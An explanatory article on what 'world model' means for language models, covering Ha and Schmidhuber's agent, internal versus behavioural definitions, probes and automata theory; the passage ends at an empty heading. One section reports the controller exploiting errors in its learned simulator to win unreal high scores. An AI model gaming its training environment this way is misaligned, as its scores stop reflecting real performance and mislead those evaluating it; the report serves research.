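# World models in language models: what the term means and what a model's behaviour can show about its internal representations

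## Ha and Schmidhuber's world model

A world model is a learning system's internal representation of its surroundings and how they change. The idea is old in psychology. In machine learning, the term owes much of its current popularity to David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018), which describes a game-playing agent with one neural network that compresses what the agent sees and another that predicts what it will see next. Researchers have since asked whether language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, contain anything comparable. A harder question is whether anyone could find out from a language model's responses alone.

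### Language models from outside and inside

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. To write an answer, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Given "Anna took the cup from the kitchen into the", a good model puts much of its probability on "garden" or "bedroom" and almost none on "although".

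The network does a great deal of arithmetic to turn text into probabilities. Its weights are the numbers set during training, which stay the same from one text to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes afresh for each text. Weights and activations together make up the internals. Behaviour is everything an outsider can observe without access to the internals: the answers, the choices among options and, where the operator releases them, the probabilities of next tokens. In the main stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network gives high probability to the tokens that come next in a very large collection of text, an objective that makes no reference to cups or their locations.

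To test whether the network keeps track of the cup, a researcher can write a few thousand stories in which she knows where the cup is at each point, record the activations while the network reads them, and train a simple function, usually a linear one, to predict the cup's location from the activations. This function, called a probe, should be simple because a powerful one might do the tracking itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network. For the method, *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) cites a 2016 paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio and a 2022 review by Yonatan Belinkov of its promises and shortcomings.

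Even a simple probe can pick up information that plays no part in the network's output. To test whether the network uses the information, the researcher intervenes on the activations, changing them so that the probe reads "garden" instead of "kitchen". She then lets the network finish its computation and checks whether the next sentence has Anna fetching the cup from the garden. If it does, she has good evidence that the network uses the information.

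### The agent's three parts

Ha and Schmidhuber built the world model into their agent as two networks, V and M, so nobody has to search for it. A third network, C, chooses actions based on what they compute. The agent learns to play by reinforcement learning. It tries out actions and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) so that it collects more reward.

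The vision component, V, compresses each frame of the game. The software first shrinks the frame to 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 12,288 numbers. An encoder turns these into a vector z of 32 numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the frame from z. Training reduces the difference between the original and rebuilt frames, with an added penalty that keeps the values of z close to a bell curve. This design is called a variational autoencoder. The vector z keeps whatever helps most in redrawing the picture, which need not be what helps in playing the game. Ha and Schmidhuber found that V reproduced unimportant brick patterns on the side walls in one game but failed to reproduce road tiles that mattered for playing another.

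M, for memory, predicts. It is a recurrent network, which means that it carries a vector h, its hidden state, from one time step to the next and updates it as it goes, so that h works as a running summary of the past. M computes

P(zₜ₊₁ | aₜ, zₜ, hₜ),

the probability of each possible next vector z, given the action a at time t, the current z and the summary h. The output is a whole distribution, a mixture of five bell curves, because a game can go more than one way from the same point. A monster may fire or hold still. A mixture can give some probability to each of those futures, where a single best guess would have to pick one or blur the two.

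C, the controller, is as small as Ha and Schmidhuber could make it. It multiplies z and h by a matrix of weights and adds a constant:

aₜ = W·(zₜ, hₜ) + b.

In the driving game, h has 256 numbers and z has 32. C outputs three actions (steering, acceleration and braking), so it has 3 × 288 + 3 = 867 parameters. V has 4,348,547 parameters and M has 422,368. Nearly all of the agent's complexity is therefore in the world model, as intended.

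One time step of play runs as follows:

1. The game delivers a frame, and V encodes it as zₜ.
2. C reads zₜ and hₜ and outputs an action.
3. The game carries out the action and returns the next frame and a reward.
4. M takes in the action, zₜ and hₜ, and computes the new hidden state hₜ₊₁.

C reads the hidden state from which M computes its predicted distribution, but never the distribution itself. The agent also does not run several candidate actions through M and compare the results. Ha and Schmidhuber say explicitly that it does not plan ahead during a race. They compare it to a baseball batter, who has no time to think about where a fast ball will go but still swings at the right place.

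V, M and C are trained in that order. First, an agent that acts at random plays 10,000 episodes while the software records its actions and the resulting frames. V learns from the frames and then converts them all into vectors, and M learns to predict the next vector from the recorded actions. C learns last, by an evolutionary method. The algorithm generates 64 variants of the controller, lets each play 16 times, and uses their average scores to generate the next 64. In the driving game, C reached an average score of 900 after 1,800 generations. Only C's training uses the reward, so V and M learn how the game looks and moves without any information about what counts as driving well.

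### Driving with and without M

The driving game, CarRacing-v0, generates a new track for each trial and rewards the agent for visiting as many of the track's tiles as possible in the least time. An agent solves the game by averaging a score of 900 over 100 consecutive trials.

When C received only z, the agent wobbled along the track, missed the sharper corners and averaged 632 ± 251. With both z and h, it averaged 906 ± 21. Ha and Schmidhuber knew of no earlier reported solution to the task. The best score on the public leaderboard was 838 ± 11, and the deep reinforcement-learning methods they list had scored between 343 and 652.

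Ha and Schmidhuber also tried a controller that read only z but had an extra layer of 40 units, for 1,443 parameters in all. It scored 788 ± 141, still below the full agent, so the full agent did not win just because its controller had more inputs. The hidden state h holds something useful that z lacks. They take this to be information about the future, which may be right, but the experiment does not quite establish it. A single frame shows where the car is but not how fast it is turning, so h would help just by retaining something of the last few frames, even if M's predictions were mediocre. Neither of the two variants without M gave the controller several frames at once, a comparison that would help separate the benefit of memory from that of prediction.

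### Training inside M's predictions

The second experiment uses the VizDoom game *Take Cover*, in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs and the agent has to dodge them. The agent's score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 over 100 rollouts (complete plays) solves the task. Ha and Schmidhuber trained M to predict whether the agent dies in the next frame as well as the next z, now a vector of 64 numbers. These two outputs let M replace the game. A program samples a next vector from M's distribution, gives it to C in place of a real observation, passes C's action back to M, and continues until M predicts a death. C learned entirely in this substitute, and the real game had supplied only the recordings of random play.

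M learned a fair amount of the game. When C chose to go left, M moved the player left, and it stopped the player at the walls. It also kept several fireballs on course at once, but it did not reliably reproduce the number of monsters.

The controller, C, also exploited flaws in M. In early trials, C learned to move so that M's monsters never fired during some rollouts, and when a fireball did begin to form, C moved in a way that extinguished it. These tactics do not work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber's conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), explains that a controller searching for high scores will drift toward situations unlike those in the training recordings. M is often wrong in those situations, and some of its errors raise the controller's score. C also reads M's hidden state, which is rather like letting a player look into the game engine's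 memory.

Their remedy was to make M less predictable. A setting called temperature, τ, controls how much randomness enters when the program samples from M's distribution. At a low temperature the samples stay close to the likeliest future, and at a high one fireballs swerve and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason. A trick that depends on one particular error in M seldom survives that much noise. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then tested it in the real game:

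| Temperature τ | Score inside M | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

Random play scores 210 ± 108, and the best score on the leaderboard was 820 ± 58. At τ = 0.10 the monsters inside M never fire, whatever the agent does, so the controller gets a nearly perfect score there but does worse than random play in the real game. Anyone who chose among the five controllers by their scores inside M would have picked the one that did worst in the real game. The controller trained at τ = 1.15 did succeed in the real game, though erratically (the spread is half the size of the average), but finding out which temperature worked required tests in that game.

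The games were simple enough that random play covered most of what M had to learn. For harder games, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed but did not test a loop in which the improved agent returns to the real environment to collect new recordings, and M is retrained on them.

### Concepts, relationships and actions

A common definition of "world model" is "an internal representation of inputs and their relations". It probably goes back to the first page of *World Models*, where Ha and Schmidhuber quote Jay Forrester, the founder of system dynamics, a method for simulating companies, cities and other systems full of feedback loops. As they quote him, nobody carries a whole government or country in his head, only "selected concepts, and relationships between them". They cite a Wikipedia address, and their wording differs slightly from Forrester's. Forrester (1971), in *Counterintuitive Behavior of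 Social Systems*, has "selected concepts and relationships which he uses to represent the real system", and Doyle and Ford (1997), in *Mental Models Concepts for System Dynamics Research*, quote him in almost the same words. The common definition departs further from Forrester, because replacing "concepts" with "inputs" loses the idea that a mental model is a selection.

Forrester's next point is more relevant to the purpose of a world model. He held that people tend to be right about how the parts of a system connect but wrong about what the system will then do, so he wanted to put their assumptions into a computer and simulate the consequences.

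The gloss leaves out prediction, where Forrester thought the difficulty began, and so leaves out predicting what follows from an action. V on its own comes close to satisfying it, because z is an internal representation of the input and retains enough of how the parts of a frame fit together for the decoder to redraw them. But the agent that had only V wobbled. M adds the action, aₜ, in P(zₜ₊₁ | aₜ, zₜ, hₜ). With z and h held fixed, changing the action from left to right changes the distribution over zₜ₊₁. *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models* (2023) gives this as the typical formulation for embodied tasks, a set of probabilities for how the state of the world changes after an agent's actions.

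Researchers still use "world model" in different senses. *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (2024), a survey that credits the 2018 work with reviving the term, divides the field into research on internal representation and research on future prediction. In *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, Oh (2026) complains that the same term covers both an explicit model of dynamics that can be run forward step by step and predictive regularities somewhere inside a large network that has no separate model of dynamics to run. Someone who reports a world model in a language model may mean either of these, or only the gloss, so the formal definitions matter.

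### Craik in 1943, Schmidhuber in 1990

The idea included actions from early on. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) proposed that an organism might carry in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality "and of its own possible actions". It could then try out alternatives, choose the best and react to situations before they arose. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* quotes this passage but replaces the words about actions with an ellipsis, so it leaves actions out much as the gloss does.

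Craik also required a model to have a "relation-structure" similar to that of the process it imitates, by which he meant that it works in the same way in the respects that matter at the time. His example is Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that combines oscillations of different frequencies so that the result follows the height of the tide at a given place. The machine looks nothing like the sea. Relations in Craik's sense are therefore relations in a working mechanism that someone can run to get an answer. He added that every such model breaks down somewhere because it differs from its original, as M's timid monsters illustrate.

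The architecture dates back to at least 1990, when Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* described a controller network paired with a model network. At each step the model network receives the last input and the controller's current action and predicts the next input, including special "pain" and "pleasure" units that represent the reward. It is trained to minimise the squared difference between its prediction and the actual input. In one version of the algorithm, the model network learns first, from randomly chosen interactions, and its weights then stay fixed while the controller learns. The 2018 agent follows the same order. In another version, both networks learn at once. Schmidhuber listed an imperfect model among the dangers of this version, since the controller learns from the model's predictions. *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*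 (Thrun, Möller and Linden, 1990) also used the term "world model" for a network that learns its environment by interaction and is then used for planning.

The 2018 agent differs from the 1990 network in three main ways. V compresses video frames before M receives them, M predicts a distribution instead of a single outcome, and an evolutionary algorithm trains the controller, replacing gradients passed back through the model.

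In both systems, the designers decided where the world model would be. They gave it its own network and training objective, and they chose which of its numbers the controller received. Ha and Schmidhuber could therefore remove M and measure the drop in performance, or run M without the game. They did not choose what each number in z or h would represent, and they had to decode z back into an image to see what V had kept, but they always knew which vector to decode.

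Unlike Ha and Schmidhuber, the designers of a language model do not assign any part of the network to represent the state of the world. They choose an architecture and an objective, next-token prediction. Quanta Magazine describes Google DeepMind and OpenAI as betting that a world model will form without being designed, given enough training data of several kinds, including video and simulations. If one has formed, researchers have no labelled vector like h that they can remove to see what happens. It is also unclear what the terms in M's formula would correspond to, because text is not divided into observations, states and actions.

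## Definitions of a world model for language models

Parts of Ha and Schmidhuber's design have counterparts in a language model. Their vision model, V, compressed each frame into a short vector. A language model compresses the text so far into a fixed-length vector and computes the next-token probabilities from it, so that vector must contain the information required for the prediction. Their memory model, M, kept a running summary of the past, as a language model's activations also do. Both systems output a probability distribution over what comes next.

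A language model does not have the agent's separate modules or marked actions. The agent played a game that responded to its moves, while a language model is trained on text that people have already written. Anyone looking for a world model in a language model first has to decide which world it would represent.

### Text, situation and author

Most literally, a language model's world is text. *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026), an opinion paper, defines a world model by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probabilities of the next state, and a distribution over starting states. Language models fit this definition exactly if the states are all possible token sequences, the only action is to choose a token, and the transition adds that token to the end. But this makes the definition too easy to meet. Even a network with random weights meets it, because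 adding a token to a text works the same way whatever the network has learned. Dubois calls language models a "degenerate" case and notes that all the content is in the choice of tokens. For evidence of a richer world model, he turns to activations, such as those of a small network trained on moves in the board game Othello, from which researchers could read the state of the board.

In the lecture *Language Models as World Models*, Jacob Andreas (2024), a computer scientist at MIT, focuses on the situation a text describes. He gives the example of Janet and Penny, who go to a shop to buy presents for Jack. A reader who follows the story keeps what Andreas calls an information state, a record of the people and things mentioned so far, their properties and their relations. The record leaves everything else open, such as the colour of a toy top in the shop. Each new sentence updates the record.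 After "She gave it to him", Jack has the top and Janet no longer does, although no sentence mentions her losing it. In one version of the story, Penny objects that Jack already has a top and begins her next sentence with "He will". In 2020, the language model GPT-3 continued with "get a top" and then had Janet say that she would get Jack one, which is hard to reconcile with an up-to-date record. Newer models get this example right.

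Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that a network predicting the next word can also infer and represent properties of the agent who probably wrote the text. On this view, the world being modelled includes the writer's beliefs and goals. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI whom Melanie Mitchell quotes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, makes the broader claim that text is "a projection of the world" and that a network trained to predict it learns about the world behind it.

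The world a text describes can differ from the world that produced it. Suppose a travel blogger writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Sydney is the capital in the situation she describes, but the process that produced her text includes an Australia whose capital is Canberra and a blogger who is mistaken. A good next-token predictor should predict that she will put the parliament in Sydney as well. A researcher who trains a probe to read "the capital of Australia" from the activations could count "Sydney" as a success or a failure, depending on which world the probe was meant to recover.

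If the world being modelled is something beyond the text, it includes the actions that people write about. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that next-token prediction can teach several kinds of prediction. To continue "She let go of the glass, and it", a network has to predict the result of an action. To continue "The glass lay in pieces because she had", it has to infer the action from its result. To continue "He was thirsty, so he", it has to choose an action. Zhu defines a world model broadly enough to cover all three, as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. Because any one of these is enough, two researchers could both report a world model under this definition and have found quite different things.

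### Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives a much tighter definition. It requires only that the network internally represent how things are, not what actions would do. The researcher chooses which world the definition refers to and must state that choice.

Their main example is a neuron that Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever found in 2017. They had trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and the activation of this one neuron turned out to predict a review's sentiment, positive or negative, as well as the best methods of the time. The definition's symbols apply to it as follows:

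| Symbol | General meaning | Sentiment neuron |
|---|---|---|
| W | the world | the circumstances in which people wrote the reviews, including their feelings |
| α | observation, which turns the world into data | writing and collecting the reviews |
| X | the input | the text of a review |
| f₁ | the first part of the network's computation | everything up to the activations |
| Z | the internal space | the activations |
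| f₂ | the rest of the computation | from the activations to the output |
| Y | the output | the next character |
| M | the model, a simplified version of W | the writer's sentiment |
| g | a simple function from Z to M | reading off one neuron |
| φ₁ | a simple function from W to M | a person's judgement of the sentiment |

This M is a space of possible values, here running from negative to positive, and has nothing to do with the memory network that Ha and Schmidhuber called M. The whole network is f = f₂∘f₁, where the small circle means that the function on the right goes first. The activations contain a world model if

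φ₁ = g∘f₁∘α.

Each side of the equation maps W to M. On the left, a person judges how the writer felt. On the right, the writer writes a review, the network reads it, and a researcher looks up the neuron's value. If the two sides agree across many reviews, the activations contain a model of the writer's sentiment. Networks rarely satisfy the equation exactly, so Li and colleagues accept a good approximation. They add that a network may combine a world model with heuristics, in which case the world model explains only part of the network's behaviour.

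The equation is informative only if g and φ₁ are simple. Otherwise, a researcher could choose any g, define φ₁ as whatever the right-hand side produces, and claim to have found a world model in any network. A very complex g might also compute the features of the world itself instead of reading them from the network, which is why researchers keep probes simple. The researcher therefore decides in advance what counts as simple. A simple g could be one that reads a single neuron, a linear function or a very small network. A simple φ₁ is usually one that a person can describe, since nobody has a mathematical formula for the world in which people write reviews.

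The people who label the sentiment know the writer's feelings only from the review, so their labels and the neuron's activation both depend on the text. If the labellers misread a sarcastic review and the neuron's activation matches their label, the case counts in favour of the model even though both are wrong. The experiment is therefore evidence for a model of the sentiment that the text expresses, and for a model of the writer's state of mind only to the extent that reviewers mean what they write. The problem is much smaller in a board game, where a researcher can calculate the true position from the rules.

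### Learned, emergent, causal and local

Even with simple functions, a network can satisfy the equation for uninteresting reasons. Li and colleagues give four further terms for sorting the cases.

A world model is *learned* if no comparably simple function of the input gives the same reading. "Comparably simple" is hard to apply to the sentiment neuron. The counterpart to reading one neuron is reading one character of the review, and no single character reveals the writer's sentiment. But a weighted count of words such as "love" and "refund" would probably do fairly well, and that is also a simple function by most standards. For cases where the two spaces are hard to compare, Li and colleagues suggest a control from John Hewitt and Percy Liang, which replaces f₁ with a random function and tests whether an equally simple g can still recover the sentiment. If it cannot, the reading probably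 depends on what the model learned in f₁.

Inputs often contain more information than they appear to. Word co-occurrence statistics already contain a rough linear model of some facts about society and geography. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found linear representations of places and dates in the activations of language models, but Li and colleagues want more evidence before calling that world model learned. They also cite Floris Takens's theorem that, under mild conditions, 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity are enough to reconstruct the motion of an n-dimensional dynamical system, up to a smooth distortion. A network given those readings could seem to have discovered a hidden system when it had only retained its input.

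The second term, *emergent*, here describes an internal model that the training task did not directly require. A network trained to label reviews as positive or negative has to represent sentiment. Radford and his colleagues' network only had to predict the next character, and one character does not reveal a reviewer's sentiment, so its model of sentiment is emergent. Other researchers use "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly during training.

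Neither condition shows that the network uses the model. For that, Radford and his colleagues fixed the neuron's value while the network wrote. With the value at zero the network produced negative text, and with the value at one it produced positive text, as human readers judged it. Li and colleagues express this with a further equation,

h∘f₂ = φ₂∘g.

Here h is a person's judgement of the sentiment in the output (not the 2018 agent's hidden state), and φ₂ predicts that judgement from the model's value. When the equation holds and the judged sentiment varies from case to case, the world model is *causal*. A causally *complete* model would determine the entire output. The sentiment neuron is far from complete, since you can't predict whether the next letter is a "t" from knowing that a reviewer is happy. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a complete world model in ChatGPT, but they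 think one could be found for artificial tasks such as adding numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. They also mention a paper that questions how much the sentiment neuron contributes to prediction, though they find its results unclear.

The last term limits the claim to certain inputs. Radford and his colleagues' result concerns product reviews, and the same neuron might track something else, or nothing, in a love letter. A *local* world model satisfies the equations for only part of W, and Li and colleagues suspect that this is the most researchers can hope to find in general-purpose systems. A report that a language model "has a world model" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the texts for which that is true.

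Ha and Schmidhuber's agent might not have a world model by this definition, as Li and colleagues remark in a footnote. If f is the network that predicts the next frame vector, a simple function of its activations may not give the position of the car or the number of fireballs. Ha and Schmidhuber could turn z back into a picture, but only with a multi-layer decoder. The sentiment neuron meets the 2025 definition but doesn't predict how the world would respond to an action, so neither sense of "world model" includes the other.

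### Definitions by behaviour

Li and colleagues contrast their approach with behavioural definitions, including one from Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024). Under that definition, a model has recovered a domain if, after every valid history, it allows exactly the continuations that the domain allows. For example, a network given chess moves as input would have to accept every legal next move and reject every illegal one at every point in any legal game.

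This is a stricter requirement than accurate prediction. A network could always rank a legal move first while missing half of the other legal moves, or do well on ordinary games but fail on strange ones. The researchers who proposed the definition consider predictive accuracy an insufficient measure, according to MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*. Quanta Magazine describes one of their networks as giving nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan without a coherent model of the street network.

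A behavioural definition can be applied to models whose weights are secret, and it does not require anyone to decide what counts as a simple g. But it needs a domain in which someone can say which continuations are valid, such as chess or street maps. It does not suit the story of Janet and Penny, because almost anything could happen next, and the bad continuations are unlikely or incoherent rather than illegal.

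Li and colleagues have two reasons for looking inside the model instead of only at its behaviour. The first is the intuition that there is no point in saying a program models tic-tac-toe if it only plays back perfect boards from a stored list of move sequences. The second is that people who argue about world models mostly want to know how a system works, and in particular whether it will keep performing well on new kinds of input. The second reason matters less with a complete test of valid continuations, since the definition covers every history. Real tests cover only a sample, so they leave open how the system will perform on other inputs.

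### Transitions and simulation

Researchers who build agents and simulators usually require a world model to predict future states as well as represent the present one. *OpenWorldLib* (2026) gives the typical definition as three probability distributions: p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) for the next state given the current state and an action, p(oₜ | sₜ) for what an observer would see in that state, and p(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ) for the reward. It adds that many tasks formally satisfy these formulas without serving the purpose of a world model. Treating text as the world raises the same problem. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) also treats predicting the next state as central, and judges a world model by the decisions it makes possible.

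Behaviour can provide much of the evidence that a model meets this kind of definition. A researcher can describe a state and an action, ask for the next state, and check the answer. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024) reports such a test of GPT-4, whose best score on transitions with non-trivial changes was 59.9%. If errors accumulate at that rate, fewer than 1% of ten-step simulations would be correct. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the score matters less than the test's design. The researcher writes the current state into the question, so a correct answer shows that the model can apply a rule of change to that state, but not that it can keep track of the state by itself.

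*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) closes this gap by requiring a latent world model to have an internal state that summarises more than the current observation, evolves in a way that predicts what follows, and reflects the consequences of actions. The definition explicitly excludes representations that encode meaning without modelling change, which probably rules out the sentiment neuron.

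Other recent definitions differ over what the internal state should keep and where it should be stored. *Physical AI* (2026) requires a state that "preserves answers", but not one from which every observation can be reconstructed. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current language models, wants something closer to a database. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, he defines world models as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of a set of entities. Language models struggle to meet this definition if "persistent" is read strictly because, as Dubois notes, they derive their state afresh from the context on each pass rather than storing it as an explicit variable. On a looser reading, it is enough that the same facts reappear each time.

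*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) applies the term to language-model agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks over many steps. An agent's world model is the information it maintains about its task and environment, including what tools do, what the user wants and what the agent itself can do. Some of this information may be implicit in the weights, but developers could also store it explicitly outside the network, where they could read it without a probe. They would still have to find out whether the network relied on it.

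A strict enough definition can rule out text-only models before anyone tests them. World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026) classifies world models by their output, such as pixels for a renderer and a faithful state for a simulator. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) objects that one internal representation could produce all of these outputs. It defines a world model as a compressed model of how the physical world changes from state to state, built with finite computing power. It also requires the model to handle every kind of sensory data, which a text-only network cannot do, however well it reasons about physics.

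### Maps, orreries and simulators

In the 2024 lecture, Andreas treats being a model as a matter of degree, which puts several of these definitions on one scale. Andreas compares models of the solar system by the questions they help someone answer.

In a blog post, Andreas presents a scale of world models that runs from a map to an orrery to a simulator. Mitchell's summary of the post puts a lookup table below the map, because the table contains answers only to a fixed set of questions. A map of the solar system shows the sizes of the planets and their distances from the sun. A person can use it to work out how much farther out Saturn is than Mercury, although nobody wrote that number down in advance, but it does not show where the planets will be in three weeks. An orrery, a mechanical model with a crank that moves the planets along their orbits, can show this and when the next eclipse is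 due. Because its orbits are built into the gears, someone who wanted to find out what would happen if Earth and Mars changed places would have to take it apart or use a simulator, which calculates the motions from the laws of gravity. A simulator can be used to answer the most questions, but it takes the most effort to set up and run.

Li and colleagues place their own definition at the level of the map, as does *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), which studies networks that read random walks among fruits placed on a graph. Their representation encodes the whole graph, so the network can compute a route from it instead of looking up each pair of neighbours. It does not describe how the graph would change over time, and the paper claims only a map. Definitions based on transitions start at the level of the orrery, which does describe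 change over time. A simulator must also give the right answer when someone changes the rules.

Andreas put language models "somewhere between maps and orreries" in 2024, and expected them to move further up mainly when they could use tools or write out intermediate steps. One of his reasons was that when researchers altered a model's activations so that it treated Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, as the chief executive of Apple, its information about Google did not change to match. He compares the edit to cutting out a piece of a map and pasting it elsewhere. Models that reason at length before answering have since become common, so his placement needs testing again.

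The scale is awkward to apply to a network. Maps and orreries have users, and Mitchell asks what could play that role in a brain or a machine. In Li and colleagues' diagram, the obvious candidate is f₂, the part of the network that turns activations into output. But then the line between model and user depends on where the researcher divides the network. The later the division, the better the model and the less computation is left for f₂. Someone who sees only the network's answers cannot observe how the work is divided. The scale does make claims easier to compare, which was its purpose. Andreas (2025) writes in *Language Models as World Models?* that some of the questions in this debate are about terminology, but the most important are empirical.

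### Objections to looking inside

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for meaning inside the network. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that words have meaning through their use in shared human practices, and on Robert Brandom, who treats an assertion as a commitment that others may challenge. A language model's sentences enter such practices, but people decide whether they are correct and answer for the consequences. On this view, no discovery about activations could show that a model means anything by "kitchen", because a representation cannot supply the social standing that meaning requires. Better answers from the model could not show this either. Fenoglio writes that "No behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion", meaning a criterion about the speaker's place in a practice.

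The objection is a strong one against some descriptions of the results. Suppose the sentiment neuron takes a high value on a sarcastic complaint full of cheerful words. It may be misrepresenting the writer's mood, or it may be correctly representing cheerful vocabulary. The equation φ₁ = g∘f₁∘α does not determine which, because the researcher chose M, and the standard of correctness comes from how people use the words "positive" and "negative", not from the network.

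This point may not matter to an engineer, though, because she can predict that lowering the neuron's value will produce complaints without deciding what the neuron means. Li and colleagues prefer their definition to questions about whether a network "understands" because experiments can settle whether a network meets it. Their disagreement with Fenoglio is largely about which questions are worth asking. If he is right, a confirmed world model still explains how the network produces its answers, but it doesn't show whether those answers mean anything to the network.

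Less sweeping objections accept internal representations but set further conditions. Craik thought that a model must share a relation-structure with what it models. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that part of a network needs more than such a correspondence to represent the world, because the correspondence must also play the right role. The paper considers it a live possibility that language models meet this condition. Interventions like those of Radford and his colleagues bear on the condition because they show whether the network uses the correspondence at all. *Beyond World Models* (2025) examines cases from the philosophy of science and concludes that representing states and their transitions would still fall short of human understanding.

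### Which definitions behaviour could satisfy

*LLM world models are mental* (2025), which tested language models on pulley systems, concludes that output tokens alone make it hard to be certain whether a model reasons with a world model. That is true of the internal definitions, but some of the others concern only outputs:

| Definition | What it requires | Could behaviour alone satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
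| Dubois, with text as the world | a choice of next token for any text | Yes, but every language model passes |
| Vafa and colleagues | exactly the valid continuations after every valid history | Yes, though a test can cover only some histories |
| *Agentic World Modeling* | prediction of the next state from a state and an action | Yes, where someone can check the predicted states |
| Andreas's map, orrery and simulator | answers to a growing range of questions without too much work by the user | In part: the answers are visible, the work inside the network is not |
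| *Physical AI* | an internal state that compresses the past and preserves answers | In part: answers can show what the system retains, but not how it compresses it |
| Marcus | persistent, updatable internal representations of entities | No |
| *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* | an internal state that evolves and reflects actions | No |
| Li and colleagues | a simple function from activations to a simplified version of the world | No |
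| Shanghai AI Laboratory | a compressed model of physical change, for all kinds of sensory data | No, and a text-only model fails in advance |

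## What input and output behaviour determines about a model's states

The behavioural definition proposed in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares the continuations a model allows with those that are valid. A complete list of the continuations a model allows would also be enough to work out which states it distinguishes and how it moves between them. The mathematics behind this dates from the 1950s and concerns finite automata, which are machines with finitely many states and a fixed rule for moving between them as they read each symbol.

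### Histories with the same continuations

A walker starts at position 1 on a line of four positions, numbered from left to right. She can move left (L) or right (R), and a sequence of moves is valid if it never takes her off either end. Once a sequence has become invalid, no further move can repair it. A researcher who has never seen the line knows only which sequences are valid, and puts them in a table with histories as rows and continuations as columns:

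| History | Position (unknown to the researcher) | No further move | L | R | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| R | 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| RR | 3 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| RRR | 4 | yes | yes | no | no |
| RL | 1 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| RRL | 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| L | off the line | no | no | no | no |

The empty history and RL have the same row, and they would still have the same row if the table had a column for every possible continuation. Two histories are equivalent if every continuation is valid after both or invalid after both. Positions 2 and 3 allow the same single moves, so nobody could distinguish them by checking the next move alone. The continuation RR does distinguish them, because it takes the walker from 2 to 4 but from 3 off the end. (LL does the same in the other direction.)

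Groups of equivalent histories behave as states. Suppose u and v are equivalent histories and the walker makes the same move, a, after each. The new histories, ua and va, must also be equivalent. If some continuation w were valid after ua but not after va, then aw would be valid after u but not after v, so u and v would not be equivalent. The current group and the move therefore determine the next group, whichever history the walker took to reach the current one.

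John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved the general result in 1957. A set of sequences is called regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly those sequences. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) states that a set is regular if and only if the histories fall into finitely many groups. The smallest automaton that accepts exactly that set has one state for each group. For the walker, it has five states, one for each position and one for having left the line.

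An automaton with fewer states than groups would give some wrong verdicts. If it were in the same state after R and after RR, for example, it would give the same verdict on the continuation RR in both cases, and one verdict would be wrong. The smallest automaton therefore has exactly one state per group. It is unique except for the names of its states, so the researcher can recover the layout of the line, but not the numbers on it.

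The groups differ only in ways that affect the sequences. If the four positions formed a ring, every move would always be valid, all histories would be equivalent, and the smallest automaton would have one state. The walker would still have a position, but it would not affect the sequences. If she shouted each time she reached a fountain, and the sequences recorded the shouts, the four positions would be distinguishable again. Likewise, a language model's behaviour can reveal a distinction only if some continuation depends on it.

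Some sets of sequences, such as the balanced sequences of brackets, have infinitely many groups. The continuation ")))" completes a balanced sequence only when exactly three brackets are unclosed. Each depth of nesting therefore needs its own state, so no finite automaton accepts exactly the balanced sequences. A language model that reads at most a fixed number of tokens can receive only finitely many histories, so its behaviour has a finite number of groups, though there may be far too many to list.

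Vafa and colleagues also prove that a model recovers a finite automaton if and only if it allows exactly the right next tokens after every history. This holds even though single moves do not distinguish positions 2 and 3, because checking single moves after all histories also checks every longer continuation. For example, RR after the history RR is the same sequence as R after the history RRR. Checking single moves after only a few histories does not cover every longer continuation.

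### Probabilities and predictive states

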